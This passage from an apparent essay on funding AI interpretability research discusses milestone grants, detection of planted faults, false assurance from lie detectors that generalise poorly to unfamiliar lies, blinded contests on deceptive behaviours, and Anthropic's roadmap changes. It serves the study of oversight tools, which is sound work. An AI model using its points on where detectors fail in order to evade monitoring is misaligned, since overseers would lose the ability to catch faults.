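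| Detection | $4 million | With 20 faulty and 20 sound copies of an open model, a team with white-box tools catches at least 4 more faults than a team without them, and raises no more false alarms | $12 million |
| Assurance | $2 million, as ten grants of $200,000 | Outside reviewers agree that a team has designed an experiment that could show whether its catch rate holds for natural faults | $6 million, shared by the best two teams |

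Detection gets more than half the money because extra funding could make a large difference there and the results are fairly easy to test. The team with white-box tools can also use black-box methods, since a probe that performs worse overall may still catch faults those methods miss. Some of the $12 million should go to an outside institute to run a larger trial on a leading model, because a company has less reason to pay for a test it might fail.

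A team that fails can try once more within six months, after writing down what it will change. If it fails again, the funding stops and the unspent money goes to the best project outside interpretability, such as control evaluations. If the money always went to another interpretability team, the foundation would never act on evidence that the whole field was disappointing.

Testing saves money but sometimes ends good projects. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the detection approach is sound, and that a sound approach passes the test 80% of the time and an unsound one 15% of the time. If the foundation pays the full $16 million at once, it has a 40% chance of fully funding a sound approach. One test with no second attempt lowers that chance to 32% and the average cost to $8.9 million, so the foundation keeps 80% of the expected benefit for 56% of the money.

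If a second attempt costs $1 million and its result is independent of the first, the chance rises to 38% and the average cost to $11.2 million. The benefit per dollar is slightly lower than with a single attempt. A funder with little money might therefore refuse second attempts, while one with plenty of money and few good teams should usually allow them.

### Short time limits and slow research

Short time limits suit detection tools, because researchers can plant faults and find out within months whether a tool catches them. Proxy tasks are useful here for the same reason. But a limit of a year or two could end research that needs five years to produce anything testable, and poor early results are weak evidence of whether such work will succeed.

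The deadline for safety counts against slow research less than we might expect. The worked forecast gave illustrative chances of 20%, 30% and 50% to deadlines in 2028, 2032 and 2040. A two-year project that starts in 2027 would have an 80% chance of finishing in time, because it would meet either of the later two deadlines. A ten-year project that starts the same year would have a 50% chance, because it would meet only the 2040 deadline. If both are equally likely to succeed, the slow project's results have to be worth 1.6 times as much to justify the same grant. An ambitious project could easily meet that standard, unlike a slow attempt to build a slightly better probe.

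Funders can limit the risk by making the first grant small. In its call, Open Philanthropy offered planning grants of three or six months for new ideas about aligning superintelligence, and admitted that it might lack the expertise to recognise the useful ones. After that stage, annual performance tests would mostly push a slow project towards easier questions. In the $30 million example, funders could guarantee the two assurance teams four years of funding, with reviewers checking each year only that each team is still working on the problem and explaining its failures honestly.

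Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues for small, early grants made by people who aren't full-time grantmakers. In 2023 Manifund's grantmakers gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia and $25,000 to the researcher Joseph Bloom, who later produced widely used interpretability tools. They also gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund values the resulting stake at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all such grants.

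But the $7.6 million is based on how much money Timaeus and Resolution later raised. It shows that Manifund's grantmakers anticipated what a larger funder would like, but it is weak evidence that anyone is safer. Manifund also chose the examples itself, in an appeal for donations. The tools are better evidence, because researchers elsewhere chose to use them.

### What a wrong bet could cost

False assurance may be the most harmful mistake. In one experiment, Anthropic trained models to recognise their own lies. The models scored 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A company that tested a detector only on the kinds of lie it was trained on would badly overestimate how well it detects others.

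In the earlier example, a company starts with a 20% suspicion of a serious fault. If it believes its scan catches 96% of faults when the real figure is 60%, it will think a clean result lowers the risk to 1% when the risk is still about 9%. Without the scan, the company might have kept the model away from critical systems, in which case a scan that works fairly well has made everyone less safe. Funders can reduce this danger by paying for tests of how often tools fail on unfamiliar faults and by requiring grantees to publish the results.

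A wrong bet also takes researchers' time away from other safety work. If 40 researchers spend three years on a method that fails, up to 120 years of work are lost. The loss is usually smaller because many of their skills transfer. DeepMind's researchers, for example, moved from sparse autoencoders to other safety problems. New researchers who learn only one technique would find this harder, so a funder should be wary of training programmes built around a single fashionable method.

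Interpretability could also speed up the AI progress that makes it urgent. Open Philanthropy suggests in its call that researchers might find "noise" in a model's weights and remove it to improve performance. Companies have strong commercial reasons to use such a finding, whether or not they use the accompanying safety tools. With the worked forecast's illustrative figures, moving every deadline six months earlier would lower the chance of having a detection tool in time by about 2 percentage points, which could cancel most of the benefit of a grant that raised the tool's chances by 3 points.

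A funder could ask grantees to agree in advance on how to handle findings that mainly improve capabilities. Keeping those findings secret would stop outsiders from checking them. For most work on probes or planted faults, I think losing that outside check is worse than the risk of publishing.

### How to avoid rewarding exaggeration

Suppose ten teams each have a 20% chance of success, but in their applications they claim anything from 15% to 60%. A funder who picks the team with the highest number still gets a 20% chance, and funds the team that exaggerated most. The other nine learn to claim more next time. Funders should therefore get their probabilities from people who won't receive the money, and use a team's own forecast mainly to judge how well it understands its work.

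Teams should still record their predictions before seeing any results, with a probability for each. The Brier score used to measure Casper's accuracy, where lower is better, also penalises exaggeration. If a team believes it has a 30% chance and says so, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If it says 80%, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64, or 0.46. The penalty matters to the team only if later grants depend partly on its past scores. Funders should also give credit for difficult projects, or teams will improve their scores by promising only what they are sure to deliver.

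An independent test is harder to pass through persuasion alone. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a blinded contest, in which the teams building detectors don't know in advance what deceptive behaviours they will face. Cadenza Labs offered the teams creating the test data $10,000 for an accepted proposal and another $15,000 if the data met an agreed specification. Like the fusion programme's milestone payments, this money is tied to something a judge can check. The data teams also get the same amount whether the detectors succeed or fail.

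Plans can change for good reasons, so funders also need a way to tell a sensible revision from a goal that has been quietly dropped. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) is a useful example. It lists dated goals and includes a public log of changes, with 12 entries between April and 19 October 2026. In May, the company delayed part of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September. It explained that it had moved resources to more urgent security work, and that early discussions had made it doubt whether isolated networks were feasible within a year or two.

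In October the company reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this project but had not focused on the physical security controls. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the earlier wording, so readers can judge that claim.

The alignment goal that Anthropic retired the same day is a more awkward case. The company had been less confident about the interpretability parts than about the rest, but the shortfall it admitted was that it had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended. Such testing doesn't necessarily involve interpretability. Anthropic had also dropped routine checks of its training data against Claude's published principles, because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. As of 19 October, it had dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but none for alignment.

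According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic accepts that falling short of its roadmap would "reflect poorly" on it. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company calls the roadmap's items public goals, not commitments. But a leader of the policy's rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Both concerns are reasonable, since a fixed target may lead a team to neglect something more important, but a team may never miss its target if it can change it at will.

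Funders could let grantees revise their goals as long as they keep the old versions public and explain each change. Funders should also ask for numerical probabilities and an outside judge, both of which are missing from Anthropic's roadmap. Anthropic's "moderate confidence" in its interpretability goal might mean 50% or 75%, so nobody can score it. A grantee could instead predict "a 60% chance that our tool catches 12 of 20 planted faults by 1 March 2028" and let the institute that planted the faults announce the result.
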